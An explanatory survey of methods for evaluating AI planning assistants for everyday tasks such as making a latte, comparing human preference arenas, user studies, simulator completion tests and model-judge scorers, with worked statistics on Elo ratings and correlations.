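PlannerArena cuts the video before the first step, so raters judge a plan for the whole task, whereas VPA scores only the next few steps. But because the person in the clip has not yet started, PlannerArena, unlike VPA, doesn't test whether a system can work out which steps are already done. An assistant that gives good advice at the beginning might still misjudge which steps remain when someone needs help halfway through.

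The researchers compared plans from six sources: two versions of VLWM, three other AI models, and the reference plans from the datasets. Chatbot Arena chooses its pairings partly on the basis of current scores, which helps when there are many competitors. With only six sources, the researchers could pair each one with every other equally often on each dataset. That makes 15 pairings on each of three datasets, or 45 combinations. Five raters, who first practiced on five solved examples, judged 550 comparisons, an average of about 12 per combination and 180 per source, which is small by the standards of public voting sites.

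### How Elo scores work

Chen and colleagues turned the votes into win rates and Elo scores. A win rate is the share of comparisons that a source won. The Elo system, which comes from chess, also accounts for the strength of the opponent. Each source started with an Elo score of 1000, which changed after each comparison.

The paper gives the settings without the formula, but *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) prints the standard version and uses the same settings. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the current scores of sources A and B. The expected result for A is:

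$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

This is A's predicted chance of winning. It is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as A moves ahead. After the vote, A's new score is:

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and $K$ sets how far a single result can move the scores. PlannerArena used $K=32$. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

In the first comparison, both sources have 1000 points and an expected result of 0.5. The winner gains $32\times(1-0.5)=16$ points and moves to 1016, while the loser drops to 984. If A instead has 1100 points and B has 900, A's expected result is 0.76, so a win adds only $32\times(1-0.76)$, or about 8 points. If B wins, A loses about 24 points and B gains them, so the unexpected result moves the scores about three times as far as the expected one.

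Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful. A lead of 200 points implies a 76% chance of winning, whether the scores are 1100 and 900 or 2100 and 1900. The average stays at the starting value because each point one competitor gains is lost by another. PlannerArena's six final scores add up to 5,999, which matches the expected 6,000 after allowing for rounding.

Updating ratings one vote at a time has a weakness: the order of the votes affects the final scores. Suppose A and B start at 1000 and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and then loses about 17.5 points in the second comparison, finishing at 998.5 against B's 1001.5. If B wins first, the final scores are reversed, so whichever won last finishes ahead despite their identical records.

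Researchers in other fields have ways to deal with this. *PICABench* (2025), a test of image editing, reshuffles the votes and repeats the calculation 50 times. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI on freelance projects, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. Chen and colleagues don't mention using either method.

### Which AI plans people preferred

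The table gives the results for the five AI systems. Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen2.5VL and PerceptionLM are models that handle both images and text, and VLWM was built from PerceptionLM. The last three columns give the win rate on each dataset.

| System | Elo score | COIN | CrossTask | Ego-Exo4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLWM System-2 | 1261 | 87.9% | 70.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1099 | 66.7% | 89.6% | 57.1% |
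| VLWM "System-1*" | 992 | 34.3% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL | 974 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 18.3% |
| PerceptionLM | 721 | 33.3% | 27.0% | 14.8% |

VLWM System-2 compares 20 plans. For each one, it predicts how the actions would change the situation, and a second model, the critic, estimates how far the result would be from the goal. The system then presents the plan with the lowest estimated distance (the "cost" in the paper).

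According to the text accompanying the results, the row labeled "System-1*", with 992 points, is VLWM with a critic that picks the highest-cost plan, meaning the one the critic rates worst. The label is easy to misread because elsewhere in the paper, System-1 is VLWM's fast mode, which writes a single plan without searching.

This changes the meaning of the paper's headline result, that System-2 improves the Elo score by 27% over System-1. The figure comes from dividing 1261 by 992, so it compares the critic's best choices with its worst. Some of the worst are nonsense, such as a highest-cost plan for fish curry that includes the step "Add significance". The result is good evidence that the critic's preferences resemble people's. It is still unknown how much searching improves on the fast mode, because the comparison did not include the fast mode.

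A percentage is also the wrong way to express a difference in Elo scores, because it depends on the starting score. If every system had started at 1500 instead of 1000, the same votes would have produced scores of 1761 and 1492, and the gain would have been 18%. The gap would still have been 269 points, which implies that System-2 would win about 82% of comparisons with the highest-cost version.

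VLWM System-2 leads overall, but on CrossTask it won 70.6% of its comparisons, while Llama-4-Maverick won 89.6%. VLWM also had some advantages over the general-purpose models. Its developers had trained it on videos from all three datasets, though not on the test videos, and it could choose among 20 plans. Llama, however, has 400 billion parameters, 50 times as many as VLWM. Llama also generated the plans that VLWM was trained on, using descriptions of the training videos, yet raters preferred VLWM's plans more often than Llama's on the other two datasets.

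The Elo scores and the win rates don't fully agree. Qwen2.5VL and the highest-cost version of VLWM both had higher Elo scores than the reference plans, which had 952 points, even though the reference plans had a higher win rate than either on all three datasets. When every source meets the same opponents equally often, the source with more wins should normally have the higher score. The order of the votes is one possible cause. Until someone recalculates the scores from the original votes, the win rates are the safer guide to the middle of the ranking.

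PlannerArena can't show whether people and exact matching rank AI planners in the same order, because VLWM is the only AI planner that Chen and colleagues tested in both PlannerArena and VPA. They compared it with Llama, Qwen and PerceptionLM in PlannerArena, and with VLaMP, VidAssist and other specialized planners in VPA. Testing all of these planners in both would have provided the missing evidence.

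### Plans with pictures

Tabassum and colleagues used both human and automatic measures to compare their system, MMPlanner, with an earlier one, TIP. Both systems produce plans with pictures. MMPlanner generates a picture for each step and works out how the step changes the objects involved, so that a picture of adding butter also shows the flour already in the bowl.

In the human study, 26 participants each saw two unlabeled plans, one from each system, for each of 12 tasks. They chose between the plans on four criteria: whether following the plan would complete the task, how useful the pictures were, whether the steps came in a logical order, and whether each picture matched its text. This gave 26 × 12 × 4 = 1,248 judgments. Participants preferred MMPlanner on all four criteria.

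The automatic results were less uniform. The researchers tested the systems on 1,000 recipes and 1,000 wikiHow articles. T-PlanScore is GPT-3.5's grade for the written plan, from 0 to 100, and the WMD score compares the written plan with a reference. CA-Score is a model's grade for how well each picture matches its step. The picture order score is the percentage of shuffled pictures that a program puts back in the correct place.

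| Automatic score | Recipes: TIP | Recipes: MMPlanner | wikiHow: TIP | wikiHow: MMPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-PlanScore | 82.00 | 82.05 | 83.00 | 84.43 |
| WMD | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CA-Score | 67.68 | 77.07 | 63.30 | 69.23 |
| Picture order | 21.70 | 27.50 | 18.79 | 23.43 |

MMPlanner's pictures are clearly ahead in both human ratings and automatic scores. The automatic scores for the written plans are nearly tied, yet participants thought MMPlanner's plans were more likely to complete the task. They may have noticed improvements in the text that the scores did not reflect. But they were judging text and pictures together, and a clear picture can make up for a vague sentence. Attractive pictures may also have made the whole plan seem more accurate. Showing the same participants only the text could separate these explanations.

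A further test supports the view that scores based on similarity to a reference miss important faults. Tabassum and colleagues put the steps of MMPlanner's recipe plans in random order, which should ruin many recipes. The WMD score rose from 0.88 to 0.89, and two other similarity scores did not change. When they instead deleted half the steps, WMD fell only to 0.87, although METEOR, which matches words, fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Someone trying to cook from the shuffled plans would quickly notice steps in the wrong order, such as baking a cake before adding the flour.

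Human ratings of individual pictures showed a similar pattern. Fourteen people rated 30 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted their steps. The pictures from the original recipes and articles averaged 4.19, as did MMPlanner's, while TIP's averaged 2.51. But the original pictures and TIP's scored almost the same on CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text (77.16 and 76.00).

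The main practical objection to asking people is the time it takes. Tabassum and colleagues say a person takes about five minutes to assess a written plan, compared with 0.7 seconds for T-PlanScore. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 80 hours to assess a system's plans for 1,000 recipes. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes large-scale anonymous voting as the closest available measure of user satisfaction, but rules it out for testing during development because every data point requires a human vote.

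## The case for measuring whether the task gets done

People follow a plan for making a latte to get a latte, so arguably the plan should be judged by whether they end up with one. How it is worded, how closely it matches a recording and how much a rater likes it matter only if they affect the result.

Judging the result also credits valid plans that nobody recorded, which can greatly raise the measured success rate. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate was 12% when it had to match one recorded path and 36% when it worked in the live environment.

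The best reason to test plans in use is to see whether an assistant can help people recover from mistakes. People who are cooking forget steps or misunderstand instructions, and an assistant that notices can still help them correct the mistake before it ruins the meal. A stored video can't show this, because the person in it does the same thing whatever the assistant advises. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for closed-loop tests, in which each piece of advice can change what the user does next.

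Current models seem to be weakest at tracking whether a task is being done correctly. *GuideMe* (2026), a benchmark of task guidance on streaming video, found that models can give step-by-step instructions but fail to detect and correct errors. *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?* also found that models struggle to confirm that a step is finished and to flag mistakes as they happen. A score for the list of steps alone therefore covers only the part of the job that models already do best.

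### Three dishes in an office kitchen

Verghese and colleagues had 18 participants each prepare two of three items: an espresso latte, a caprese salad, and a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich. Participants wore camera glasses and started without help, following a script for the first few steps in any workable order. For the latte, they put a cup in the machine, made a double espresso and poured milk into a metal pitcher. The assistant then had to guide them, via earbuds, to froth the milk and pour it in. The salad and the sandwich each had three steps left at the handover. The assistant had access to the goal but not the script.

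Participants asked for one step at a time and could skip advice that was impossible, irrelevant or already done. An attempt ended when the assistant gave a finishing instruction, such as serving the dish, or when the participant skipped three instructions in a row. It also ended after $n+2$ completed actions, where $n$ is the number of steps left in the script. The two extra actions left room for optional steps. The attempt counted as a success only if the participant and the study administrator independently agreed that the result was the intended dish.

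The researchers compared two assistants built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The text-based assistant, which the paper calls Socratic, received the video only as a summary of written descriptions of two-second clips. The vision-conditioned assistant received both text and a numerical encoding of a few video frames.

Afterwards, the researchers ran both models on the stored videos of the unassisted steps and had them predict the remaining steps all at once. The table compares these offline scores with the online results with users.

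| Assistant | Tasks completed | Online mIoU | Offline mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 27.8% | 30.4% | 40.3% |
| Vision-conditioned | 16.7% | 23.0% | 44.0% |

The Socratic assistant did better with users on both measures, but the vision-conditioned one did better on the stored videos. The vision-conditioned assistant also did better on four-step plans in CrossTask, with an mIoU of 45.5% against the Socratic assistant's 37.4%. A developer who relied on mIoU from stored videos would have picked the assistant that completed fewer tasks.

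### How much the reversal shows

Each assistant had about 18 attempts, so the completion rates amount to five successes for the Socratic assistant and three for the other. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of two or more about 69% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 51% for the Socratic assistant and about 6% to 39% for the other. No one completed the sandwich with either assistant, so all eight successes came from the latte and the salad.

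The two mIoU columns also measure different tasks. Offline, the models produced a whole list at once. Online, they gave one step at a time and had to work out after each one what the user had done. An assistant that loses track can keep suggesting finished steps, which adds wrong steps to the comparison and lowers mIoU. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this may explain part of the gap.

They also describe offline mIoU as an inflated measure of online performance, but their procedure held the offline scores down too. The models had to predict $n+2$ steps when only $n$ remained. If the reference contains just the scripted steps and the predictions are all different, then even a perfect plan is limited to:

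$$\text{mIoU}\le\frac{n}{n+2}$$

That is 50% for the latte and 60% for the other two dishes. The offline scores of 40.3% and 44.0% are therefore better than they look, and subtracting the online scores from them doesn't cleanly measure inflation.

Changes to the models also complicate the comparison. To keep the live assistants fast, the researchers cut the video into equal clips instead of using a separate model to find where each step began. When they tested these live versions on CrossTask, the vision-conditioned model's accuracy at predicting the next step fell from 27.2% to 23.3%, while the Socratic model's fell only from 22.8% to 22.5%. The assistants' task in the kitchen was also to predict the next step. The two live versions were almost tied on this offline measure, which is compatible with five successes against three.

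Another offline test, predicting the next 20 actions in long first-person videos, ranked the models in the same order as their results in the kitchen, though the Socratic model's error was only slightly lower (0.929 versus 0.932). The study therefore shows that mIoU for a whole plan can favor one assistant while a small user study favors another, but not that offline scores in general fail to indicate performance in use. With only two assistants, a score unrelated to real performance would still get the order right half the time, so one reversal can't show how often mIoU gets it wrong.

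### Errors that offline scores miss

The study's evidence about how the assistants failed is stronger, because the researchers could watch each failure happen. Participants skipped 105 pieces of advice, for these reasons:

| Reason for skipping | Socratic | Vision-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Already done | 33 | 32 |
| Impossible in this setting | 16 | 13 |
| Irrelevant to the task | 7 | 4 |

Of the 105 skipped steps, 65 were ones the participant had already done, or 62% (the paper's text gives 63%). These are mostly failures to recognize progress, such as telling someone to slice a tomato that is already in slices. Much of the impossible advice would have suited a different kitchen, such as grinding coffee beans for a latte when the participants had an automatic machine. A repeated step counts as one more wrong label in an offline score, but a person following the advice has to stop, work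 out that it is wrong and ask again, and may lose confidence in later advice.

In half of the successful attempts, the assistants also failed to recognize that the dish was finished. VPA can't detect this problem because it fixes the number of steps in advance. The completion rate doesn't reflect it either, since the attempt still counts as a success. A person who knows what a latte looks like will stop anyway, but a robot might keep adding milk.

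Optional steps cause the opposite problem. A suggestion to add sugar lowers the plan's match with the recording, even though the result is still a latte. The order of steps can vary too. Verghese and colleagues show five sequences of steps that lead to a latte, and exact matching against any one would reject the other four. mIoU ignores order, so it would accept all five, but it would also accept a plan that adds the milk before steaming it.

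Knowing why the assistants failed helped in designing a better planner. Verghese (2026), in *Strategies for Robot Learning from Human Data*, presents a system that drafts likely next steps, then generates questions about the video and uses the answers to choose between them. It estimates each answer's usefulness by how much it changes the probabilities of the next steps. In tests of task completion in a simulator and on a two-armed robot, the system's success rate was up to 28% higher than that of the comparison methods.

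### Comparing people with and without the assistant

Verghese and colleagues had no group that worked without an assistant, so their completion rates can't show whether the advice helped. Two of the five Socratic successes were by people who had never done the task before, which is encouraging, but they might have succeeded without the assistant.

In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues had 12 participants make tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and apply a tourniquet. Each participant did every task once with only its name and goal, once with written instructions, and once with an AI assistant in an augmented-reality headset. The order varied between participants, and annotators judged success and errors from the videos.

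The researchers define two average success rates. If task $k$ has $n_k$ attempts and $s_k$ successes, and there are $K$ tasks, the two are:

$$\text{Macro}=\frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k}\qquad \text{Micro}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{s_k}{n_k}$$

The macro rate pools all attempts, so tasks with more attempts count for more, while the micro rate weights every task equally. Many other papers swap the two names. The framework also measures the time taken, the share of steps with errors, and whether the assistant's instruction fits the step the user has reached. It separates critical errors, which make the task impossible to complete without starting over, from lesser ones such as using the wrong object.

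The table gives the results for people doing a task for the first time, with the pooled success rate.

| Guidance | Success rate | Steps with errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 38.8% | 106 seconds |
| Written instructions | 28.6% | 18.4% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70.0% | 16.4% | 187 seconds |

People succeeded more than twice as often with the assistant as with written instructions, but they made errors in almost the same share of steps. One possible reason is that the assistant caught the errors that ruin a task, while people with written instructions made more of them. The result could also be due to chance, because twelve people doing four tasks can supply at most 48 first attempts, divided among three kinds of guidance. A success rate of 28.6% could mean as few as two successes in seven attempts.

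People using the assistant also took 76% longer than people with no guidance, which a completion rate alone would not have shown. The delay hardly matters when making tea but could matter a great deal when applying a tourniquet.

People who had used the assistant succeeded 66.7% of the time when they later did the same task without guidance, compared with 50.0% for people who had started with written instructions. Practice alone probably explains much of the improvement in both groups, and the numbers are again small. Still, the result is a measure of whether people learned the task, which only a study with people can provide.

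These results provide little evidence about how well AI writes plans, because the assistant took its steps from a stored library, then used a camera, a timer and conversation to guide the user through them. If the written instructions contained much the same steps, the difference in success came mainly from how the plan was delivered. Participants rated the assistant only 3.07 out of 5 overall, so an assistant may be helpful without being well liked.

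A partner can make a task slower. *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, had people work alone, with another person, or with a robot guided by a language model. Pairs of people did better than individuals. But when two AI agents worked together without central control, they took 1.3 times as many steps as one agent, largely because each kept poor track of what the other was doing.

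### Turning cooking videos into worlds that respond

Simulators make completion tests easier to run, but most use invented homes. In *EGO2WORLD*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from HD-EPIC, which contains 41 hours of unscripted cooking filmed in nine real kitchens. They converted the annotations of 101 videos into groups of actions and derived 8,306 rules. Each rule specifies what must be true before an action and what changes afterwards. For example, inserting a coffee capsule requires an open, empty machine and a capsule in the agent's hand. Afterwards, the machine is loaded and the hand is empty. People checked about 15% of the rules.

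The simulator keeps a full record of the kitchen, but the AI agent's own record is based on what it has observed and may be incomplete or out of date. In one example, the agent opened the coffee machine and tried to insert a capsule it had not yet located. The simulator rejected the action and returned the reason. The agent then checked an image of the storage cabinet, found a capsule, fetched it and made the coffee. A completion test gives the agent credit for recovering, whereas a comparison with the recorded steps would treat the failed attempt as a deviation.

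Cheng and colleagues score each agent in several ways. Action F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula as BERTScore, but it counts actions that match the recording instead of similar words. They also report the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded. The paper uses "TCR" for the share of the recording's key actions that the agent completed, which differs from the usual task completion rate. The world-state score is the share of things changed by the recorded actions, such as where a cup is or whether it is full, that the agent also left in the right state.

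The table compares four of the agents on the same 47 tasks. The symbolic planner searches for plans using formal rules, and the template planner follows fixed patterns. The last two use a language model.

| Agent | Action F1 | Tasks succeeded | Key actions done | World-state score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner | 0.865 | 40 of 47 | 57.9% | 30.9% |
| Template planner | 0.801 | 43 of 47 | 60.9% | 23.9% |
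| Language model with feedback | 0.768 | 44 of 47 | 75.4% | 32.1% |
| Language model with feedback, images and memory | 0.773 | 42 of 47 | 73.1% | 35.2% |

The symbolic planner's actions match the recordings best, but of these four agents it succeeded in the fewest tasks and completed the smallest share of key actions. The difference of four tasks could easily be chance, but the difference of more than 17 percentage points in key actions is stronger evidence that it performed worse. All four agents succeeded in most tasks but left at least 64% of the relevant objects' properties in the wrong state, perhaps because an agent can make the coffee and still leave the cupboard open.

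The paper's more dramatic contrast deserves less weight. A language model without lasting memory had a higher F1 than the agent with memory (0.818 against 0.773), yet it succeeded in 64.1% of tasks against 89.4%. The two agents probably faced different tasks, because these percentages correspond to 59 of 92 tasks and 42 of 47, and the figures for the agent with memory repeat those from the smaller set. That agent's world-state score is also 35.2% in one table and 92.7% in another, so the two tables seem to use different calculations.

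The recordings still influence what counts as success, because Cheng and colleagues obtain the goal states by replaying the recorded actions. They acknowledge that a good plan with its steps in a different order may receive only partial credit. The simulator's rules are also stricter than those of a real kitchen. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions, the simulator rejected 41% of them, although every task still counted as a success. And because the simulator has no continuous physics, it can't test whether someone has scalded the milk.

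### Simulated users

The agents in EGO2WORLD do the cooking themselves, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they could guide someone else. Zheng and colleagues test guidance, with a language model playing the user. Their 315 scenarios cover cooking, household tasks and phone settings. The simulated users vary in skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance for interruptions. They also make planned mistakes, such as forgetting a step or plating raw food, and the assistant has to notice each mistake and persuade the user to correct it.

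The simulation keeps running while the assistant works out its reply, so good advice can arrive too late. The user must reach the goal within $2(T+\alpha)$, where $T$ is the time for a run without errors and $\alpha$ is an allowance for the planned events. The best assistant tested, Claude Opus 5.5, got users to the goal within this limit in 53.5% of cases, averaged over the three settings. It is far more capable than the models in the 2024 kitchen study, but the two completion rates can't be compared because the tasks and rules differ.

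A simulated user may not behave like a person, and an assistant can adapt to the simulated user's habits. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model with one version of Gemini as the user. The model's success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points when the same version played the user in testing, but by only 3.3 points in a separate test with a newer version. Other differences between the tests may have contributed, but the smaller gain is a reason not to assume that progress with simulated users will carry over to real ones.

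### The cost of testing with people

Trials with people need many attempts when the only outcome is success or failure, because each attempt then yields little information. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between Verghese and colleagues' two assistants, a trial would need roughly 215 attempts with each assistant, about 12 times as many as their study had.

Even a large trial can end with few successes, and recording how far people get can then reveal a benefit that the final result misses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work, in 39 four-hour sessions. Only four of the 77 who could use language models and five of the 76 who had only other internet resources completed the main sequence of tasks. But when the researchers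 counted progress through the individual steps, the group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 points. Measuring progress this way requires deciding in advance which steps count.

The choice of participants also affects the result. *Generative Tutorial* (2026) tested live visual instructions on 24 people from a university, aged 20 to 32, in a prepared workspace with fixed procedures. Such a study can't show how the instructions would work for older people or in a cluttered garage. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants used product instructions rewritten by AI, and their accuracy stayed below 50%. AI tool failures took up a substantial part of their time.

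Some plans are too dangerous to test by having people follow them. If a plan for changing a tire omits the step of securing the car, a volunteer who follows it could be injured. Researchers have to screen such plans first, using expert review, a simulator or an automatic scorer.

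## The case for automatic scorers checked against people

People can recognize a good plan even if nobody recorded it, but rating plans is too slow to repeat for every version of a planner. Instead, people can rate a sample of plans once, and researchers can then grade all other plans with the automatic scorer that agrees best with those ratings.

An automatic scorer only has to come closer to people's judgment than exact matching, the usual low-effort method, even if it is less accurate than a person. It can grade 1,000 plans where a human study might cover 50, so its random errors are more likely to cancel out. It can also apply the same standard to this year's planner and last year's, whereas a new panel of raters may be stricter than the old one. If the scorer is a language model, it can assess a plan in any wording and give credit for a sensible alternative to the recording.

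The case for automatic scorers depends on checking them against human ratings. A scorer that does well on the plans people rated may still do badly on the plans researchers give it later.

### How a model judge works

A model judge grades a plan using some context and written instructions. In *WorldGuide*, Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built one for a system that generates a video of a task, such as cooking or origami, from a starting picture and a goal. One part of the system writes the next step and another turns it into a short clip, which the first part uses to choose a further step or stop. Because the steps are text, the researchers could grade the plan separately from the video.

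Their judge, GPT-5.2, receives the task, WorldGuide's plan and the reference plan, but not the video. The instructions describe the reference as "one valid procedure" and tell the judge not to require a step-by-step match. The judge should accept equivalent actions, coarser or finer steps, harmless changes of order, and other procedures that reach the same goal. It should mark a plan down for missing prerequisites, impossible orders and pointless repetition. It gives four scores:

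- **Plan Accuracy:** whether the steps are correct and cover what the task requires.
- **Order Score:** whether each step comes after the steps it depends on.
- **Repeat/Skip:** how much the plan repeats or leaves out (lower is better).
- **Plan Success:** whether the plan would achieve the goal if someone carried out every step correctly.

For the latte, a judge that follows these instructions would accept steaming the milk before pouring the espresso and reject pouring the milk before steaming it. But the judge has no view of the kitchen, so it can't detect that a plan to grind coffee beans is useless to someone with a capsule machine.

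Deria and colleagues tested the planner in two ways. In the first, it chose each step using recorded clips and the correct earlier steps. In the second, it had only its own earlier steps and the clips WorldGuide had generated from them.

| What the planner received | Plan Accuracy | Order Score | Repeat/Skip | Plan Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded clips, correct earlier steps | 79.66 | 72.56 | 14.71 | 47.04% |
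| Its own steps and generated clips | 64.03 | 79.45 | 15.73 | 91.75% |

Plan Accuracy is lower in the second test, yet Plan Success is almost twice as high. A reasonable explanation is that the recording kept putting the planner back on course in the first test, so its predictions may not have formed one coherent plan, while in the second test it could follow its own route to the goal. But the judge may also have been inconsistent, or too generous when asked whether a plan would work. Human ratings of the same plans could settle this, but the paper has none. Its human study covers a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which grades the videos. The text judge's instructions are sensible, but there is no published check of its scores against human ratings.

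Grading the text separately was still useful. According to the video judge, only 33.33% of WorldGuide's videos show a finished task. When the researchers replaced the planner's steps with the reference steps, the figure rose to only 38.82%, so most of the failures probably come from turning steps into video rather than from the plans.

### Agreement about systems and agreement about plans

Researchers usually report agreement between a scorer and people as a rank correlation. Suppose people and the scorer each rank $n$ systems, with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of system $i$. Spearman's rank correlation is:

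$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's version looks at pairs of systems. If people and the scorer put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, it is:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Pearson's correlation, written $r$, measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line.

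Any of these can compare either systems or single plans, and the two comparisons can give very different results. In this invented example, people and a scorer each grade plans from three planners on four tasks, using a scale of 1 to 5. Each cell shows the people's grade, then the scorer's.

| Task | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a latte | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Change a tire | 5 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
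| Put up a shelf | 2 / 5 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Cook pasta | 4 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| **Average** | **4 / 4** | **3 / 3** | **2 / 2** |

The averages are identical, so the rank correlation between systems is 1. Over the 12 single plans, though, Pearson's correlation is only 0.30. Comparing plans within each task gives 12 pairs, and the scorer gives the higher score to the plan people prefer in six of them, no better than chance. It gives people's favorite plan the top score only in the pasta task.

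A developer could rely on this scorer to choose which planner to release, but an assistant could not rely on it to choose which of several draft plans to show a user. Reward models have the same problem, because training a planner on their scores also rewards one plan over another. Lu and colleagues' correlations of 0.16 to 0.32 for single plans show that the pattern occurs in practice, although their scorers were older text-similarity measures, not model judges.

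### Choosing a judge on 16 cases

Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, checked the judge that scores plans in their benchmark. The benchmark has 258 Persian instructions about photographs of homes and offices. Some instructions are ambiguous and others are impossible, such as putting a laptop in a bag that is too small. The planner must write the steps or explain why the task can't be done. The judge receives the instruction, photograph, reference plan and new plan, and gives a yes-or-no verdict.

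To choose the judge, the researchers tried seven models from OpenAI and Google with three kinds of prompt: no examples, text examples, and examples with both text and pictures. Each combination had to classify 16 plans, half of which were correct. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified 14 of the 16 correctly (an accuracy of 0.88).

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 97%. Picking the best of 21 combinations also favors a lucky one. If all 21 were right 75% of the time and erred independently, the best would get at least 14 out of 16 about 99% of the time. Their errors probably overlapped, since every combination was tested on the same cases. That overlap reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A fresh set of cases would have given a fairer estimate of the chosen combination's accuracy.

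A later test came closer to this. Three people rated 79 plans that the researchers' systems had written for real instructions, without knowing which system wrote each plan or how the automatic scorers had graded it. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.584 with the average human rating. The researchers' own formula, PGOS-FA, reached 0.679. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge accounted for 34% of the variation in the ratings and the formula for 46%. The judge was at a disadvantage because a yes-or-no verdict can't reproduce the difference between a 2 and a 3, or between a 4 and a 5.

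The PGOS-FA result is among the better evidence for using automatic scorers. Rank correlations between individual raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, and the correlation between PGOS-FA and the average rating was 0.623, so the formula matched the panel about as closely as the raters matched each other. This comparison slightly favors the formula because the average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's.

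But the raters were asked how well each plan agreed with the reference plan, not whether it would work. A good plan that used a different approach would deserve a low rating under those instructions. The study therefore can't show whether either scorer recognizes valid alternatives, which is the main advantage a model judge is supposed to have over matching. Pourasghari and colleagues describe one plan that scored near zero because it used a different object from the reference, although the choice was arguably a reasonable reading of the instruction.

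### Sensitive scorers and accurate ones

PGOS-FA splits each step into a verb and nouns, pairs the steps of the two plans by meaning, and lowers the score for missing or extra steps. Order accounts for 30% of the score. When the researchers shuffled 233 reference plans, the order part fell from 1 to 0.531, lowering the full score by about 0.14. On the 16 test cases, correct plans averaged 0.88 and incorrect ones 0.60. The drop from shuffling is about half the difference between those averages, even where the new order would ruin the task. That is still better than the similarity scores that Tabassum and colleagues tested, which hardly changed when plans were shuffled.

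The researchers also compared versions of their planner, and the results depended on the scorer. None of 36 comparisons was statistically significant on the judge's verdicts. On PGOS-FA, all 14 comparisons between the basic planner and a version given example plans were significant. On the 99 test tasks, one improved version raised PGOS-FA from 0.376 to 0.524, while the share of plans the judge accepted rose only from 21.2% to 25.3%.

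Pourasghari and colleagues count this in favor of PGOS-FA, and a graded score does carry more information than a yes or no. But the examples given to the improved planner were reference plans from the same dataset. The planner may have picked up the dataset's phrasing and usual level of detail from them, which would raise its similarity to the references even if few additional plans were correct. Human ratings of both versions on the same tasks would show how much of the gain came from better plans.

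Model judges also have a practical weakness, which is that a provider can withdraw or update them. Old and new scores are then no longer comparable, and the researchers need to repeat the human check. They had a similar problem in their follow-up experiments, where they had to use substitutes for two models that were no longer available to them. All seven candidate judges are now outdated, so the 2026 results may understate what a current model could do.

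Some researchers compare two automatic scorers with each other instead. The X Square Robot Team (2026), in *X-Planner*, graded two-step robot plans with BERTScore and with a judge called Doubao Judge:

| Planner | BERTScore | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| kimi3 | 0.9108 | 1.434 |
| X-Planner | 0.9011 | 1.411 |
| Qwen | 0.8878 | 1.367 |
| Doubao | 0.8846 | 1.366 |

Both scorers rank the four systems in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24, so this is probably not a coincidence, though the judge separates the last two systems by only 0.001. But no people took part, and both scorers compared the plans with the same reference annotations, so they could agree because both give higher scores to plans closer to the reference. *X-Planner* also reports tests on real robots, but those compare it with other robot-control systems and leave out kimi3, Qwen and Doubao.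 The paper therefore can't show whether either text score predicts what a robot would achieve.

### What a correlation from 13 models can show

An automatic score for a planner can come from an exam on related skills instead of from its plans, if the exam results predict how people would rate the plans. *A2Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten existing benchmarks that ask about pictures and videos. Of their 24,519 questions, 43.1% concern spatial relations and only 4.5% concern decisions and planning. The researchers used AI agents to sort the questions into eight skills and select a varied sample of up to 500 for each. This left 3,781 questions, with 13.2% each for spatial relations and planning.

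For comparison, people watched videos of eight everyday settings, including a home, a grocery store and a laboratory. They graded 13 models' step-by-step plans on eight criteria, without knowing which model wrote each plan. Rebalancing the questions raised the Spearman correlation with these human scores from 0.83 to 0.85, and the Kendall correlation from 0.64 to 0.72.

Thirteen models form 78 pairs. The original benchmarks put 14 of them in the opposite order from people, and the rebalanced version 11. It corrected five pairs and got two others wrong that had been right before. Zhang and colleagues single out one of the corrected pairs, two models from the Qwen family:

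| Model | Original score | Rebalanced score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.36 | 61.47 | 62.5 |
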